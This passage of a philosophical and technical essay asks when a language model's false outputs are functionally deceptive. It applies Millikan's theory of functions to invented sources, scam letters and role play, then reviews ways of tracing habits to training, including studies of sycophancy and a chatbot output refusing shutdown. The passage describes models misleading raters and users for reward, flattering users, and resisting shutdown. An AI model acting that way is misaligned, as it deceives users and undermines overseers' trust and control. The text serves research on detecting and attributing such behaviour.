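In an invented example, a model answers tax questions. Raters have four minutes and no access to the tax code. When an answer cites a section that doesn't exist, 70% believe the deduction it describes is allowed, compared with 30% when it cites nothing. Raters who have the tax code reject the citation, and the answer loses its advantage. The developer trained the reward model on judgments of this model's own answers. The receiver is a person who can't look up the law, the false state is "the law allows this deduction", and that belief raised the reward.

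After release, a freelancer without access to the tax code reads such an answer, claims the deduction and owes a penalty. The model has deceived him, even though he was never a rater. An accountant looks up the section, finds nothing and ignores the answer, so the model has failed to deceive her. A third user files late because he reads the date 4/5 in the answer as 4 May instead of the intended 5 April. He also has a false belief, but it is a side effect, because the model was not rewarded in training when people misread dates.

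## Judging lies that a pretrained model copied from people

Suppose a model that has only been through pretraining is given the opening of a story in which a man with a clipboard knocks at an old woman's door. The model continues the story by having him say that he was mending a roof nearby, noticed that some of her tiles had slipped, and can fix them for half price if she pays cash today. No rater approved anything this model wrote. It can produce a con artist's sales pitch because people wrote such pitches, sometimes to cheat homeowners and sometimes for novels or police warnings.

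Pretraining does not depend on what readers come to believe, so it is unclear how the copied lies could have the function of deceiving anyone. Under Ruth Millikan's theory of functions, that function could come from the history of the words or from the purpose of the person using them.

### Functions from copying and functions from a maker

In the rough definition that Millikan (1989) gives in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, a thing has an effect F as a proper function if it meets one of two conditions:

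- It is a copy of earlier things that did F, partly because of the features it shares with them, and it exists because they did F. This is a direct proper function.
- It is the product of something that had F as a proper function in the circumstances, and that normally achieves F by producing things of this kind. This is a derived proper function.

Millikan counts one thing as a copy of another if a difference in the earlier thing would have led to the same difference in the later one. Things linked by copying form a family. Hearts form a family indirectly, because cells copy the genes that build hearts.

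Something completely new can have a derived function. Millikan's standard example is a chameleon's skin, and Roloff sets out the steps in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*.

| Item | What it is supposed to do | Millikan's term |
|---|---|---|
| The mechanism that rearranges pigment in the skin | Make the skin match whatever the chameleon is sitting on | Relational direct function |
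| The same mechanism, on a mottled branch | Make the skin green and brown | Adapted function |
| The green and brown pattern | Hide the chameleon from predators | Derived function |

Even if no chameleon ever had this exact pattern before, the pattern has the function of hiding the animal, because earlier mechanisms of the same kind hid chameleons by matching their skin to the background. (Roloff notes that colour changes may also serve as social signals.) The pattern inherits only the functions that the mechanism performs by producing it. A pattern that matches the background badly can still have this function, as long as the mechanism produced it in roughly the normal way.

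A pretrained model works somewhat like the chameleon's skin. Training shaped it to produce text that fits whatever comes before, so the roofer's patter fits the story's opening as the skin's pattern matches the branch. But matching skin persisted because it made predators overlook the chameleon, whereas pretraining favours text only for fitting. So even if pretraining gives a model functions, which philosophers dispute, the patter cannot get the function of fooling people from it. That function would have to come from the people who wrote such patter before or from whoever asked for it now.

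### How lies depend on true statements

People rarely copy whole sentences, but they do copy words and grammatical forms, as Millikan (1995) points out in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*. Speakers keep using a form because it often enough affects hearers in the way they want. Hearers keep responding in the usual way because they often enough benefit. In *The Language–Thought Partnership* (2014), Millikan calls an effect that encourages both sides to continue a "stabilizing function". (This differs from Shea's stabilised function, which doesn't require a speaker and a hearer.)

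The form we use for statements has the function of giving hearers true beliefs. It can stay in use even if many statements are false, but if too many were, hearers would have no reason to keep believing them, and nobody could learn the language.

When the roofer falsely says "your tiles have slipped", he causes a false belief by using a kind of sentence that exists because it often conveys truths. Millikan describes lying as a conflict between the public function of the words and the speaker's private purpose. The lie depends on honest speech, much as the firefly's false reply depends on real females giving the same reply.

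Some philosophers doubt that statements have the function of producing beliefs. According to Jacob's *Millikan's Teleosemantics and Communicative Agency*, Gloria Origgi and Dan Sperber object that a hearer can understand a statement without believing it, so they place its function at an earlier stage of comprehension. On that view, the roofer's lie would not interfere with the public function of his words, because the old woman understood them. Jacob suggests that Millikan could reply that functions often go unfulfilled. *Millikan, meaning and minimalism* describes her conventions as allowing for hearers who don't believe what they are told. Neither side thinks that statements have the function of deceiving people, so a model's false statement doesn't have a deceptive function just because it is a statement.

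### Whether deception carries over with meaning

If an ant happens to trace the words "Nero played while Rome burned" on a beach, it hasn't said anything about Nero. Some researchers think a language model's words are meaningless in the same way. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, argues that the model's words have meaning because they belong to a language that already exists.

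On Millikan's theory, words get their meaning from their lineage, not from the mental state of whoever produces them. A model learns from a huge record of people using words for particular purposes. According to Grindrod, those purposes help explain which words the model writes, but they don't explain the ant's marks. A simple program that chooses each word by looking only at the previous one would also fail this test, because it captures too little of why people used the words.

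Grindrod reaches a similar result using the philosopher Gareth Evans's account of names. Evans distinguished between producers, who deal with a named thing directly and can add to what people know about it, and consumers, who rely on that shared information. A language model is only ever a consumer, but everyone alive today is also a consumer of the name "Aristotle" and can still use it to talk about him.

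Unlike Coelho Mollo and Millière, Grindrod doesn't rely on RLHF, so the argument covers a model that has only been pretrained. Grindrod argues that it would be odd if a fairly marginal stage of training determined whether a model's words have meaning. The argument requires a theory on which words can have meaning without an intention behind each use, and philosophers disagree about whether they can. Grindrod also concedes that people's purposes explain a model's words in an unusual way, through a massive analysis of past text.

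Even if Grindrod is right about meaning, deceptive functions don't pass to a model as easily as meanings do. "Tiles" means tiles in the roofer's patter because honest and dishonest speakers use the word in the same way. Honest roofers also say "your tiles have slipped", so that sentence has no deceptive function in general, even if many cheats have used it. A deceptive function can pass to a model only if it belongs to something that people kept copying *because* it deceived others. By Grindrod's standard, the function must also help explain why the model wrote the words on this occasion.

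### A seller's lie about a car

In an invented example, a man advertises a used car as having had one careful owner, a retired vet. The car has had five owners, and he hopes a buyer will believe him. Later, a model pretrained on text that includes his advertisement writes the same words about another car.

The seller's sentence got its deceptive function from his intention. Jacob explains such functions with a screwdriver. Screwdrivers have the direct function of turning screws. When someone uses one to drive a particular screw, that screwdriver also has the derived function of driving that screw. A replica of it would not have this second function. Similarly, the model copied the seller's words but not his intention, so its output did not inherit the deceptive function that his intention gave them. The software that collected the page for the training text would have done so whether or not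 anyone believed the advertisement.

So the model's output is an error and not deception, even if a buyer believes it. Some philosophers deny that a single intention can give anything a function. They would reach the same verdict, because they think the original sentence had no deceptive function to pass on. The verdict could change if other sellers had noticed that mentioning the retired vet helped sell cars and had started to mention him too.

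### A letter that spread because it fooled people

In a familiar fraud, a stranger writes to ask for help moving a fortune out of his country, offers the reader a share, and later asks for a fee. Suppose swindlers kept reusing the versions that brought in money and dropped the others. The surviving wording then exists because it gave people false beliefs, so it has a direct function of doing so. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Millikan allows functions to come from the selection of memes, which are cultural items that people copy.

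The letter can have this function even if nearly everyone ignores it and its readers don't benefit. A direct function requires only that the copies exist because of the effect, whereas a stabilizing function must benefit both speaker and hearer.

If a pretrained model continues the letter, its text is a copy by Millikan's test, because the model would have written about a general's widow instead of a prince if the swindlers had. The letter's success also helps explain the output, since the letter would be much rarer in the training text if it had never worked. One can even treat the model's disposition to write the letter as a copy of the swindlers' habit, passed on through the letters they sent.

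The model's version of the letter can have a function even though pretraining would copy a shopping list just as readily. Genes have functions, and the enzyme that copies DNA copies useful and useless ones alike. Whether the model's version has a function depends on why there were so many copies of the letter for the model to learn from.

A more serious problem is that many of those copies may not have come from swindlers. Jacob points out that, on Millikan's view, people copy a form together with its use in a context, so the same words can belong to different families. Police who print the letter on their website are trying to warn people. If 900 of the 1,000 copies in the training text came from such warnings, the model may have learned the letter mainly as an example of fraud. Researchers could remove the swindlers' own copies, repeat the training and see whether the model still wrote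 the letter as a real offer.

The letter is functionally deceptive if its wording spread by fooling people and the model uses it the way swindlers did. If the model instead writes the letter under the heading "How to spot a scam", it continues the way police used it. In the deceptive case, the function comes from the history of the fraud, so judging the letter deceptive gives no evidence about what the developer rewarded.

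A model may also copy only the swindlers' general style and write a new letter about an unpaid parking fine. It would then be harder to show that the letter had inherited a deceptive function. A judge would need to identify something more specific that the model copied, such as a false deadline, and show that it too had spread because it fooled people.

### A letter written to order

Suppose a user wants to cheat a neighbour, Mrs Lang. He types "Dear Mrs Lang, your bank has frozen your account", and the pretrained model writes the rest of the letter. Nobody has written this letter before, but like a screwdriver, it gets a derived function from the person using it. The user is the deceiver because he gives the letter the function of making Mrs Lang believe that her account is frozen.

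If a bank gave the model the same opening to produce an example for its staff, the identical letter would have the function of teaching them to recognise fraud. The model's weights are the same in both cases, so we can't infer from the letter's derived function whether training gave the model a deceptive disposition. Under the working definition, the user's purpose is a separate finding, as a developer's would be.

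The conflict can also arise when the speaker is honest. Suppose an honest charity worker asks for a fundraising appeal, and the model reproduces a letter that fake charities have used successfully, including a false promise that a donor will match every gift. Jacob notes that a piece of language can have one purpose from its history and a different one from its speaker. In an ordinary lie, a dishonest speaker uses an honest form of words. Here the wording itself has a deceptive function, so donors could be deceived although nobody involved intended it.

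### Popular misconceptions

Many falsehoods in pretraining text were not lies. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests models on 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. For example, a model asked what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot may reply that they get arthritis, because people often say so. The researchers called such answers imitative falsehoods. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. Larger models generally did worse, which makes sense if they are better at imitating what people write. However, the researchers chose some questions because a large model tended to get them wrong, which could exaggerate the effect of size.

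*TruthfulQA* is now mainly of historical interest. Its questions have been public since 2021, so newer models may have seen them in training. In 2025, Turner and Kurzeja showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that simple rules could score nearly 80% on a multiple-choice version without using the questions. The test's creators have since released a revised version. Even revised, the test measures only whether an answer is true, so it can't distinguish a misconception from a lie that the model copied.

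Misconceptions are a difficult case for the working definition. People repeat the claim about knuckles because they believe it, and they believe it because others repeated it. The claim persists by causing a false belief, much as the swindlers' letter does, so someone could argue that causing this belief is its function.

The answer depends on whether we describe people as copying a single claim or a broader habit. The broader description fits health advice better, because people pass on true and false claims in the same way, as long as they believe them. The habit survives because enough of the advice is true to be useful. Swindlers, by contrast, send the letter only when there is no fortune to share. The claim about knuckles is a failure of the health-advice habit, so it is an error whether a person or a pretrained model repeats it. In Evans's terms, the model is a consumer that has taken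 over a false piece of shared information.

This verdict is less certain for a misconception that somebody profits from. If sellers of a useless supplement keep repeating a claim because customers who believe it buy more, the claim may have spread much as the swindlers' letter did. A model that learned the claim from their advertisements could have copied its deceptive function too.

### The con artist as a character

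In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds propose thinking of a chatbot as playing a character. They distinguish between a chatbot that makes something up, one that repeats a falsehood from its training as if in good faith, and one that plays a character who deceives on purpose. On this reading, the roofer deceives the old woman but the model deceives nobody, just as an actor playing Iago doesn't deceive the audience when Iago deceives Othello.

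The role-play reading explains how a pretrained model can write the roofer's lies and then, a paragraph later, the words of the police officer who arrests him. Neither passage has to express what the model believes. But this reading is about who intends to deceive, and words can get a function from something other than an intention. The roofer doesn't exist, so his intention can't give his words a function outside the story. His lines may still be stock phrases that real cheats kept using because they worked, and that history could give them the function of deceiving.

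The patter at the start of this section is not deceptive, because the story's readers know that they are reading fiction and the model is using the lines as a novelist would. But if someone connects the model to a telephone and householders hear the same lines as a real offer, those who believe it are deceived, even if the model is only playing a character. Shanahan and colleagues also warn that a model playing a dangerous character can do real harm if it has access to tools such as email. In the phone calls, the patter would have a derived function from the person who set them up, and perhaps also a direct function from the cheats whose phrases the model copied.

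## Deciding which training phase fixes the function

Different phases of training can affect the same habit in different ways. Pretraining may teach a model to invent a source occasionally, because some people do. Preference training may then make invented sources common because raters believe them, and later training may make them rare again. If the released model still occasionally invents a source, whether that is deceptive depends on which phase gives the habit its function. Biologists have a similar difficulty with traits that are no longer useful.

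### Vestiges and recent selection

Sterelny and Griffiths (1999), in *Sex and Death*, call the human appendix a relic of earlier selection. It evolved because it housed bacteria that break down cellulose, which people no longer need to digest. Biologists treat such vestigial traits as standard examples of traits without a function. But according to Schwartz (1999), in *Proper Function and Recent Selection*, some leading etiological theories set no limit on how long ago the relevant selection happened. On those theories, the appendix still has the function of helping to digest cellulose.

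A theory based only on a trait's origins can also leave out functions the trait acquired later. Feathers may have first spread because they kept animals warm, and bones may have begun as stores of phosphate. If only the first round of selection counted, flight would not be a function of feathers.

In 1994, Godfrey-Smith proposed the modern-history theory, on which a trait's functions are the powers that "explain the recent maintenance of a trait in a selective context". The full definition, which Schwartz quotes, requires the trait to belong to a family of copies and be part of a biological system. The trait must also exist now partly because earlier members of the family did something in the recent past that made such systems fitter. On this theory, feathers have the function of flight, while the appendix has no function. A language model isn't a biological system, so anyone who applies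 the theory to training has to drop that condition and replace fitness with reward.

Godfrey-Smith did not define "recent", and Artiga and Paternotte, who adopt his theory, accept that there may be no principled way to do so. Paul Griffiths, who developed a similar theory, came closer by requiring a period long enough for a useless trait to shrink, given the mutation rate and population size. Recency then depends on how many chances there have been to lose the trait, not directly on the number of years. This suits language models well, because a model can have many such chances in a week of training and may have none in a year of use after release.

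### Deceptions that do not last

One objection to functional accounts of deception is that deceptive traits never last long enough to acquire functions. Receivers evolve to detect the deception and deceivers evolve to evade detection, so the traits on both sides keep changing. Godfrey-Smith has argued that selection would act against deception once it became common enough.

Artiga and Paternotte reply that a trait can have a function without being permanent or universal. Some male scorpion flies imitate females to get the food that other males offer in courtship. Not every male does it, but nobody doubts that the imitation is an adaptation. Similarly, a society where everyone lied might collapse, yet every human society seems to have had some liars. Artiga and Paternotte add that most traits probably look unstable over a long enough period. The modern-history theory requires only that a trait's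 effect explains why the trait has persisted recently.

Preference training could maintain a deceptive habit in the same way. In a hypothetical example, an answer with a made-up source earns a reward of 0.9 when such answers are very rare. Raters grow more suspicious as they see more of them, so the reward falls by 0.01 for every percentage point of answers that contain a made-up source. Honestly admitting that it has no source always earns the model 0.7. Training therefore makes made-up sources more common until they appear in 20% of answers, where they also earn 0.7. Above 20%, they earn less than honesty, so training makes them less common again. The habit persists because it still fools enough raters.

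The objection is even weaker once the model is released, because the developer has fixed the weights. Raters and users may learn to distrust the model's sources, but this cannot change the weights.

### The remaining 5%

Suppose a model answers questions for which it has no real source. It invents a source in 1% of these answers after pretraining and in 20% after preference training, and researchers have shown that the rate rose because raters believed the invented sources. The developer then adds honesty training, in which graders look up each source and penalise invented ones. The rate falls to 5%, and the developer releases the model.

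| Rule for fixing the function | Are the remaining 5% functionally deceptive? |
|---|---|
| Origin theory: the first effect that training selected the habit for | Yes, because preference training first selected it, for misleading raters |
| Recent-history theory: the effect that explains its recent persistence | It depends on why honesty training left some of it |
| Last-phase-only rule: whatever the final phase selected it for | No, unless invented sources also fooled the graders in honesty training |

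The origin theory's conclusion rests on the assumption that pretraining introduced the habit without giving it a function, much as a mutation introduces a trait. Someone who thinks pretraining can also give functions might place the origin in pretraining. The habit's first function would then be to produce probable text, and the remaining 5% would be errors, unless the model had copied phrasing that spread because it fooled people.

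The last-phase-only rule is simple but hard to defend. If a developer ended training with a few hours of practice at rhyming poems, the model's use of sources might not change at all. Yet under the rule, its invented sources would lose any deceptive function they had, because the final phase did not select them for anything.

On the recent-history theory, it matters which questions the 5% of invented sources occur on. Honesty training may have eliminated invented sources on three quarters of the questions but never included the last quarter, which was about local by-laws. If the rate on those questions is still 20%, the overall rate is 0.25 × 20%, or 5%. Or honesty training may have covered every kind of question but stopped early, leaving a rate of 5% on each kind.

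By Griffiths' measure, the habit is still deceptive on questions about by-laws, because honesty training gave it no chance to shrink there, which makes preference training the last relevant period. If honesty training instead covered every question and was steadily removing the habit, the remaining habit is a vestige. A user who then believes one of those sources has been misled by an error, though the same habit was deceptive in an earlier version of the model.

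The habit still misleads users and can harm them, and calling it a vestige doesn't excuse the developer for releasing the model. The label means only that the habit's success at misleading people no longer explains why it persists. If the graders had missed some invented sources and rewarded them as real, their mistakes might explain why the rate was still 5% and not 1%. In that case, honesty training itself would have given the habit a deceptive function.

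The by-laws case is realistic because a habit can survive later training in contexts that the training did not cover, as seems to have happened in the conditional misalignment experiment.

### What keeps a habit in a network

In animals, a trait that has stopped being useful tends to decay, because mutations damage it and selection no longer removes them. Cave-dwelling species lose their sight this way. A trait that lasts a long time is therefore probably still useful, though Schwartz warns that biologists rarely have the data to prove it.

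A habit's survival is weaker evidence that something is maintaining it in a network than in an organism, because weights do not mutate. If nothing in a phase of training pushes on a weight, it normally stays where it was. Some developers use weight decay, which steadily shrinks weights, but it does so regardless of how the model's answers affect readers. Training on other tasks is the closest thing to mutation, since it disturbs weights that several habits share. If a habit survived a lot of training that would ordinarily have eroded it, that would be some reason to think something was maintaining it.

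That something might be a penalty for drifting from an earlier model. Suppose honesty training penalises drift from the model that preference training produced, with the strength β = 0.2, and gives honest answers 0.31 more reward than invented sources. By the formula for penalised training given earlier, the share of invented sources settles in proportion to

0.20 × exp(−0.31/0.2) ≈ 0.042

while honest answers keep their 0.80. Dividing 0.042 by the total of 0.842 gives 5%. More training of the same kind would not lower the rate any further, even though no grader had been fooled. Without the penalty, it would keep falling towards zero.

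The penalty preserves whatever the earlier model did, useful or not, so it doesn't retain invented sources because of their effect on anyone. It works more like inheritance than selection. On an origin theory, the habit of inventing sources keeps the deceptive function it got from preference training, just as a copied gene keeps its function. On the modern-history theory, the habit is a vestige, because the model produced alternatives during honesty training and the training favoured them.

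Godfrey-Smith conceded that animal traits might also persist largely through "various kinds of inertia", and that many claims about their functions would then be false. Schwartz thinks this concession is fatal because it would leave biologists unsure whether hearts have the function of pumping blood. He describes two ways a useful trait can persist without selection for its use.

Sometimes selection maintains the trait because of a different effect. Researchers disabled the gene Syk in mice to study its role in the immune system, but most of the mice died before or just after birth, apparently because their blood vessels had not developed properly. Selection may therefore keep the gene for what it does in the embryo. A habit of inventing sources could likewise survive honesty training because it shares weights with the ability to cite real ones. If researchers suppressed the habit and the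 model became worse at citing real sources, that would support this explanation without ruling out others.

In other cases, there is no variation for selection to act on. Suppose preference training has gone so far that every answer sampled for a prompt invents a source and earns a reward of 0.9 by fooling the rater. Under a method such as GRPO, equal rewards produce no change in the model. If this goes on for long enough, a strict modern-history theory implies that the habit has lost its deceptive function, because nothing has recently selected it. It would be strange for the habit to lose that function only because it fooled the rater every time.

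Schwartz's own theory, the Continuing Usefulness account, avoids this result. On this account, a trait has a function if selection favoured it for some effect at any time in the past, and if that effect has recently made an important contribution to survival and reproduction. If we replace survival and reproduction with reward, invented sources meet both conditions, because preference training once favoured them for fooling raters and they still earn reward that way. Griffiths' version has the same implication, because it counts selection that would have acted if the usual variation had arisen.

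For a trained model, Griffiths' measure seems the most useful of these. A judge would find the latest phase that had a real chance of weakening the habit, and ask why the habit survived. If a later phase never tested the habit, the habit keeps its earlier function. The measure gives no clear answer when a phase tested the habit only a handful of times, and the judge should then say that the verdict is uncertain.

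### Phases that repeat

Developers often alternate between phases instead of running each one once, as in the timeline above. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its R1 model (2025) by alternating two rounds of supervised fine-tuning with two of reinforcement learning. The second round of fine-tuning started again from the pretrained model, and much of its training text was selected from answers by the version that had already gone through reinforcement learning.

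In a process like this, the final model learns from the answers of the model trained in the first round of reinforcement learning, without inheriting its weights. A trick that fooled graders in the first round could therefore pass to the final model, unless the developer's selection of answers removed it. The final model would be copying the trick in Millikan's sense, because it would have learned a different trick if the earlier model had used one. So even when a developer went back to older weights, a judge has to find out where the examples for the next phase came from.

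### After release

Once a developer has released a model and fixed its weights, its habits keep their functions rather than becoming vestiges, even though there is no longer any selection among alternative answers. In much the same way, the parts of a seed that has spent fifty years in a freezer keep their functions, although selection has not acted on it in that time. By Griffiths' measure, no relevant period has passed for the released model, so a habit that was deceptive at release remains deceptive for as long as the model is in use.

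If the users all later get a search tool that flags invented sources, the model's habit of inventing them will stop misleading them. The habit will still have the function of deceiving but will fail to fulfil it, like the signal of a firefly whose prey has grown wary. It could become a vestige only if the developer trained the model further and the habit survived for some reason other than misleading users.

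Retraining on users' reactions starts a new period of selection. If users who believe an invented source give the answer a thumbs-up, training on those ratings can renew the deceptive function, and the users' false beliefs now help maintain it. The remaining 5% might have been a vestige at release and become deceptive again in the next version. If users mostly give bad ratings when they look up a source and can't find it, retraining will reduce the habit instead.

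Developers also select among whole versions of a model, as OpenAI did when it withdrew a GPT-4o update in 2025. This is in one way closer to natural selection than training is, because developers choose among complete models and build new ones from those they keep. But each version has a huge number of habits, and most of them survive only because people liked the version for other reasons.

A habit can occasionally determine which version of a model a developer keeps. In a hypothetical example, a developer compares two versions and keeps the one whose answers satisfy users more often. Version A satisfies users with 80% of its answers and version B with 78%. Version A invents a source in 5% of its answers, and users are satisfied with 90% of those. They would have been satisfied with only 40% if version A had admitted that it had no source. The invented sources therefore add 0.05 × (0.9 −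 0.4), or 2.5 percentage points, to version A's score. Without them, version A would have scored 77.5%, and the developer would have kept version B.

If users liked those answers because they believed the sources, version A survived partly because it misled them, even though its weights had not changed since release. A single choice like this is a very short history of selection. But a developer who repeatedly chose versions this way could build a deceptive habit without rewarding any individual answer.

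## Reconstructing why an output was selected

In the examples so far, we already knew why training had favoured a habit. With a real model, an investigator has to work this out from whatever records the developer kept. It makes sense to go through them in this order, because each one narrows the search in the next:

1. saved checkpoints, which are copies of the weights from different points in training and show when the habit became more common
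2. the answers the model gave during that period, with their scores
3. the raters' comparisons, and the instructions the raters had
4. every version of the reward model, or of whatever else produced the scores
5. the training data

The training data comes last because it is usually the largest of these records, and it helps to know first which phase of training to search.

### Dating the habit with checkpoints

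An investigator can find out when a habit appeared in training by giving each checkpoint the same prompts and counting how often the habit occurs. Two groups have done this for sycophancy in OLMo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, which releases the model's checkpoints and training data. Both measured how often the model gave up a correct answer when the user objected, but they reached different conclusions.

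In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked a model multiple-choice questions and then challenged its answers in eleven ways, such as "Are you sure?" The model gave in 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% of the time after direct preference optimisation (DPO), a kind of preference training that learns from pairs of chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

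Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, asked models maths and medical questions, then challenged their answers with rebuttals that escalated from simple disagreement to citations. By their measure, one model gave in 78.4% of the time before any fine-tuning, when nobody had judged any of its answers, 60.5% after fine-tuning, and 63.8% after preference training with DPO. They had to discard incoherent answers, which were especially common before fine-tuning. Across three models and three tests of sycophancy, the score after fine-tuning was always at least 92% of the score after preference training. The researchers conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy.

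The two groups used different prompts, so both could be right about what they measured. They agree that another model, Tülu 3, became slightly less likely to give in after DPO. "Sycophancy" may cover several habits that arose at different times, so an investigator should use prompts like the one that produced the suspect output to find out when that habit arose.

### Logged answers and a plague of goblins

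OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is one good example of a developer tracing an unwanted but harmless habit to a reward. The company's models came to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%.

A later investigation found that goblin mentions were concentrated among users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality for the chatbot. This personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so its responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as the others. This was a reason to look at how OpenAI had trained the personality.

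The researchers compared answers to the same reinforcement learning tasks, some of which mentioned the creatures and some of which didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, a reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with creatures higher. Comparing answers to the same task was important because some tasks might lead to both mentions of goblins and high scores.

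The model also mentioned goblins without the Nerdy prompt, although the reward applied only with it. When OpenAI tracked both conditions over training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each, so the habit had probably spread from one to the other. The company also found many mentions of goblins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It thinks such a habit can pass into later training when developers reuse models' answers as examples.

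An investigator could do the same with invented sources by checking whether answers containing them outscored other answers to the same question. That would identify the reward responsible, but not what about the answers earned it. OpenAI's explanation also has a gap, because the company removed the reward and filtered the data but doesn't report training two otherwise identical models, one with that reward and one without.

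This kind of search requires logs that contain the answers themselves. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, wanted to examine individual answers from a reinforcement learning run, but the logs held only hashes of them, which are short codes from which the original text can't be recovered. Nautiyal had to generate new answers from a saved checkpoint instead.

### The comparisons and the instructions

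If the scores came from people's judgments, the investigator next needs to know what those people preferred and what they thought they were judging. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examines three public datasets of human comparisons, using a language model to label users' claims and measure how strongly each answer agreed with the user. The table shows, in percentage points, how often people preferred the answer that agreed more with the user, minus how often they preferred the one that agreed less.

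| Dataset | Who chose | All comparisons | User made a valid factual claim | User made an invalid moral claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, as if they had written the request | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of an open website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Chatbot Arena's users often preferred answers that supported an invalid moral claim, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred answers that didn't. An investigator therefore can't assume that one group of raters rewarded flattery because another group did. The labels are fairly reliable, since the grader matched experts' judgments on 92.9% of 99 test examples, but they only show which answers people chose, not what those people believed.

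Sometimes the records show that nobody compared the answers. For about half of OLMo 3's preference pairs, the chosen answer always came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected answer from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The developers assumed the larger model's answers would be better. Blank and colleagues found that these pairs caused most of the rise in sycophancy. When they trained the model only on pairs of this kind, it gave in 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% when they swapped the chosen and rejected answers.

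The larger Qwen model is 22.5 times as likely to give in as the smaller one. Blank and colleagues trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of teachers, and the ratio between the two teachers' rates of giving in predicted the student's rate well (R² = 0.76). So OLMo 3 seems to have learned much of this habit from the contrast between two other models, and it was not rewarded in this phase for giving a rater a false belief. It could still have copied the habit from Qwen3-32B, which could have acquired it by misleading people. An investigator would also need Qwen's training records to find out.

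### Versions of the reward

Developers replace reward models during training, so an answer's score depends on when the model gave it. If the developer kept every version, an investigator can score the same stored answers with each one. If answers with invented sources suddenly score better under the fourth version than under the third, the investigator would first examine the comparisons added between those two versions.

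The records should also include how much weight each reward signal had. A habit can spread because a signal that had discouraged it lost influence, as OpenAI believes happened with its GPT-4o update, even if the raters' judgments stayed the same.

When a language model scores the outputs, the investigator needs the rubric it was given. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model using rubrics that emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy, and compared it with models trained on rubrics that played those values down. After 1,000 steps, the rubrics emphasising these values had produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement. But the researchers had picked values that seemed likely to have this effect, and values picked at random increased such agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. A rubric's warm wording therefore doesn't show that it rewarded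 flattery.

### Three ways to search the training data

Investigators can use training-data attribution to estimate which training examples made a given output more or less likely. They can also search the training data for matching text, or remove suspect examples and retrain the model.

Text matching needs the fewest resources of these methods. It searches the training data for passages that share wording with the output, and does not require access to the weights. It works well for habits with distinctive vocabulary, such as mentioning goblins. It could also show whether most copies of a fraudulent letter in the data came from swindlers or from police warnings.

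However, a model can learn a habit from examples that don't contain it. Blank and colleagues searched OLMo 3's preference data for conversations in which a user corrected a fact. They found only eleven, and the model didn't wrongly give in during any of them. Training on the preference data still more than doubled how often the model gave in.

Influence functions don't rely on shared wording. They estimate how the probability of an output would change if one training example had counted slightly more. For a training example *z* and an output *q*, the influence is

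influence(*z*, *q*) = g_qᵀ H⁻¹ g_z

where

- g_q is the gradient of the output's log-probability, a list of how fast it rises as each weight increases
- g_z is the same list for the training example
- H is the curvature matrix, which contains the second derivatives of the average training loss and measures how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values
- H⁻¹ is the inverse of H, and the raised T means that we multiply matching entries of the two lists and add the results

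The formula comes from balancing two pushes on the weights. At the end of training, the loss is at its lowest point, so there is no net push. If *z* then counts slightly more, by ε, it pushes the weights by εg_z. As the weights move by Δθ, the rest of the training data pushes back by HΔθ. The two pushes balance when Δθ = εH⁻¹g_z. Multiplying this change by g_q gives the change in the output's log-probability, and dividing by ε gives the influence.

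In an invented example, a model has two weights, and the gradient for the output is (1, 2). Two training examples, A and B, have the gradients (2, 1) and (−1, 1). The simplest choice for H is the identity matrix, which treats every direction alike. The other choice in the table, diag(4, 1), describes a loss that curves four times as much along the first weight as along the second.

| Training example | Influence with the identity matrix | Influence with diag(4, 1) |
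|---|---|---|
| A: (2, 1) | 1×2 + 2×1 = 4 | (1×2)/4 + 2×1 = 2.5 |
| B: (−1, 1) | 1×(−1) + 2×1 = 1 | (1×(−1))/4 + 2×1 = 1.75 |

Both examples made the output more likely overall. With the identity matrix, A appears four times as influential as B. When the rest of the data constrains the first weight more tightly, A appears less than one and a half times as influential, because part of its effect comes through that weight. B's influence rises because its effect through that weight made the output less likely, and the tighter constraint reduces that effect.

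Nobody can calculate H in full for a large model. For a model with 52 billion weights, H would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) used an approximation to apply the method to models of up to that size. One test output was a chatbot's refusal to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential passages merely shared words with the output, such as "continue" and "existing". For the largest model, the most influential passages included a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer pleads with its crew to stay, and a story about a man struggling to survive in a desert. A text search for the chatbot's words would probably have missed both.

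Grosse and colleagues searched only a fraction of the pretraining text and did not cover preference training. They also warn that influence functions poorly predict what would happen if someone trained the network on different data.

An investigator can test directly whether the suspect examples caused the habit by removing them, repeating the training and measuring the habit again. A second run should remove the same number of examples at random, to show whether the habit would have changed anyway. This is expensive because every test requires another training run, and it is hardly practical for the pretraining of a large model. The result also applies only to removal. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that removing an example, changing its weight and replacing it are different interventions, and that an estimate for one doesn't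 carry over to the others.

### How well attribution works

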